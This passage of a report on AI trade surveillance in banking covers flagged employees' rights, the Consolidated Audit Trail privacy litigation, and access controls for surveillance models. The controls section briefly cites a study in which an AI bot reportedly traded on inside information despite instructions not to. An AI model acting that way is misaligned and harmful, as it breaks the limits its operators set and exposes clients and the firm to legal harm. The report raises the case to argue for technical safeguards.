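The bank must keep many business messages for years whether or not a model flags them, but the alert creates a new record linking Ben's name to possible insider trading. The five-year retention rule for suspicious orders and trades may not cover a joke about a party, so the bank could delete Ben's name from the alert after a few months and keep an anonymous copy for testing.

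Ben will probably never learn about the alert. In Europe he can ask for the personal data that the bank holds about him and have factual errors corrected, but he has little reason to ask because nobody has told him that an analyst read his conversation. If he did ask, the bank could withhold information that would harm an investigation, and it is not allowed to tell him about a report to the regulator. The bank could tell all staff once a year how many of their conversations people had opened, leaving out any that were part of an active investigation. This would not reveal which phrases raise alerts.

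Employees flagged by surveillance have more chance to defend themselves if the case becomes disciplinary. Under the UK's Acas code, employers should tell them what is alleged, show them the evidence and let them respond. They will need the original messages, because a model's summary might leave out details that support their defence. They should also be able to have the decision reviewed by someone outside the original investigation.

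A wrong decision about an employee can hurt their chances of being hired elsewhere, because British financial firms exchange references that cover at least the previous six years and include certain breaches of the conduct rules. Since September 2026 these breaches can include serious bullying or harassment, so a mistake in monitoring workplace culture could damage a career as much as a mistake about insider trading.

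In the United States, a broker that dismisses a registered employee must report the reason to FINRA within 30 days, on a form that future employers in the industry can see. New York's highest court ruled in 2007 that employees cannot sue for defamation over what a firm writes on this form. They can ask an arbitration panel to have the form corrected.

### Investors and the Consolidated Audit Trail

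Investors have even less contact with the systems that monitor them. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which FINRA's manipulation models use, covers every order, cancellation and trade in American shares and options. It includes the records of more than 100 million investors, according to Wilson and colleagues. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to submit most individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. The database can still link a person's trades through a code, and the SEC can ask the broker for that person's name.

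In April 2024 two investors and the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, sued the SEC in Texas over a database of investors' trades. Their lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance argue in *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026) that Congress never authorised the database, that collecting everyone's trades without suspicion is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, and that it reveals private choices about investments and donations.

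The SEC (2024) replied that the Securities Exchange Act gives it the authority, as it did for earlier audit trails. The agency also argued that combining information investors voluntarily gave their brokers does not raise a Fourth Amendment issue. This rests on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they share with a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976, but in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it refused to extend the doctrine to a detailed history of a mobile phone's location, partly because such records reveal so much about a person's life.

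The main question is whether a complete record of someone's trades is more like a bank statement or a location history. Trades reveal less about daily life than locations do, and regulators could already request trading records from brokers. But a regulator that requests records case by case needs some reason to choose each person, while the database already holds everyone's records. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that *Chatrie v. United States*, a June 2026 Supreme Court decision on phone-location data, strengthens their case.

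Wilson and colleagues also raise the issue of fair notice, the principle that people must be able to know in advance what the law forbids. If inside information about one company can make it illegal to trade shares in any "economically linked" company, as in the case against Panuwat, an insider may not know which shares to avoid. They argue that regulators must then search the whole market after each announcement, and that predictable links would let them use short watchlists instead. They also report that about one in five public companies now have policies banning such trading, which give their employees some warning.

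The fair-notice argument is a better objection to the shadow-trading theory than to the database. Wilson and colleagues say shadow trading is the only SEC enforcement use that requires searching all the records before there is a suspect. But FINRA's manipulation models also search market-wide data without a suspect, and they would still need that data if courts rejected the shadow-trading theory.

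No court appears to have decided the constitutional claims. Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al* reports that the SEC asked for a pause in June 2025 because planned changes to the database could make the case unnecessary. Katten's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue* reports that the judge suspended the case until January 2026. The judge later granted another six months. In July 2026 the SEC asked for a third pause, and the plaintiffs objected. Brokers have continued to submit data.

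In a separate case over who pays for the database, the federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the funding plan in July 2025 as "arbitrary and capricious" but put its ruling on hold while the SEC reconsidered the costs (Bloomberg Law, *Citadel Securities Wins Case Over SEC Audit Trail Funding*, 2025). The court did not decide whether the database violates investors' privacy. Citadel Securities and a trade group have since challenged another SEC order in the same court, and *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (Berry and Coleman, 2026) supports their challenge.

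### Controls on the surveillance system

A surveillance system that reads every deal team's messages has access to more inside information than almost any banker. An analyst could ask it which companies will receive a bid this week and get a useful answer. The bank therefore has to protect its clients' secrets from the system's users, as well as protecting its staff from unnecessary searches.

Michael, Griswold and colleagues, in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, recommend that financial firms consider separating data by deal, encrypting restricted data and limiting which models and people can use it. They warn of "cross-deal contamination", in which an AI agent puts information from several deals into one shared store. For example, an agent that investigates Tom's purchase might save a note about the Northmere bid, and that note might later be retrieved when another user asks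 about food companies. The agent should have access only to the records for its current case, and only until the case closes.

Telling the model to keep secrets is not enough. Michael and colleagues cite a 2023 British study in which an AI bot reportedly traded on inside information despite instructions not to. Technical permissions are safer than instructions because they stop the model from retrieving the information at all. They also matter legally because the SEC can penalise a firm for weak controls over inside information even if nobody trades on it.

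Every search should leave a record of who ran it, whose messages they opened, when and for which case. Someone outside the surveillance team can then look for searches with no matching case, such as an analyst's search of a former partner's messages. System administrators should not be able to change or delete these logs. The logs contain personal data, so they need a deletion date, but they have to last long enough for an auditor to spot a pattern.

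No single person should control a whole decision. If one manager could raise the score limit, close the resulting gap in the records and approve the quality check, she could protect a favoured trader without anyone noticing. One employee could propose a change to a prompt or limit, and another outside the team could approve it after seeing test results. In 1LoD's survey, 78% of surveillance heads reported to the head of compliance, which gives them some independence from the traders. 1LoD also describes surveillance teams that sat within the business, where managers resisted sharing information or tried to influence an investigation.

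Seventy percent of firms had dedicated testing or quality-assurance staff within the surveillance function. These staff can find ordinary mistakes, but the system also needs testing by an independent auditor, who should not report to the person who runs it. The auditor could select 100 closed alerts, check whether the analysts opened only what they needed, and try to retrieve a confidential deal using an account that should not have access to it.

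Retention limits should cover the model's working data as well as the messages. A firm may have to keep Maya's original message for years, but it may not need a permanent copy in every prompt, search index and draft summary. If it uses a vendor's hosted model, the contract should state how long the vendor keeps this material and forbid the vendor from using it to train models for other customers. The firm should also monitor surveillance staff's own trades and send any alerts to someone outside their team.
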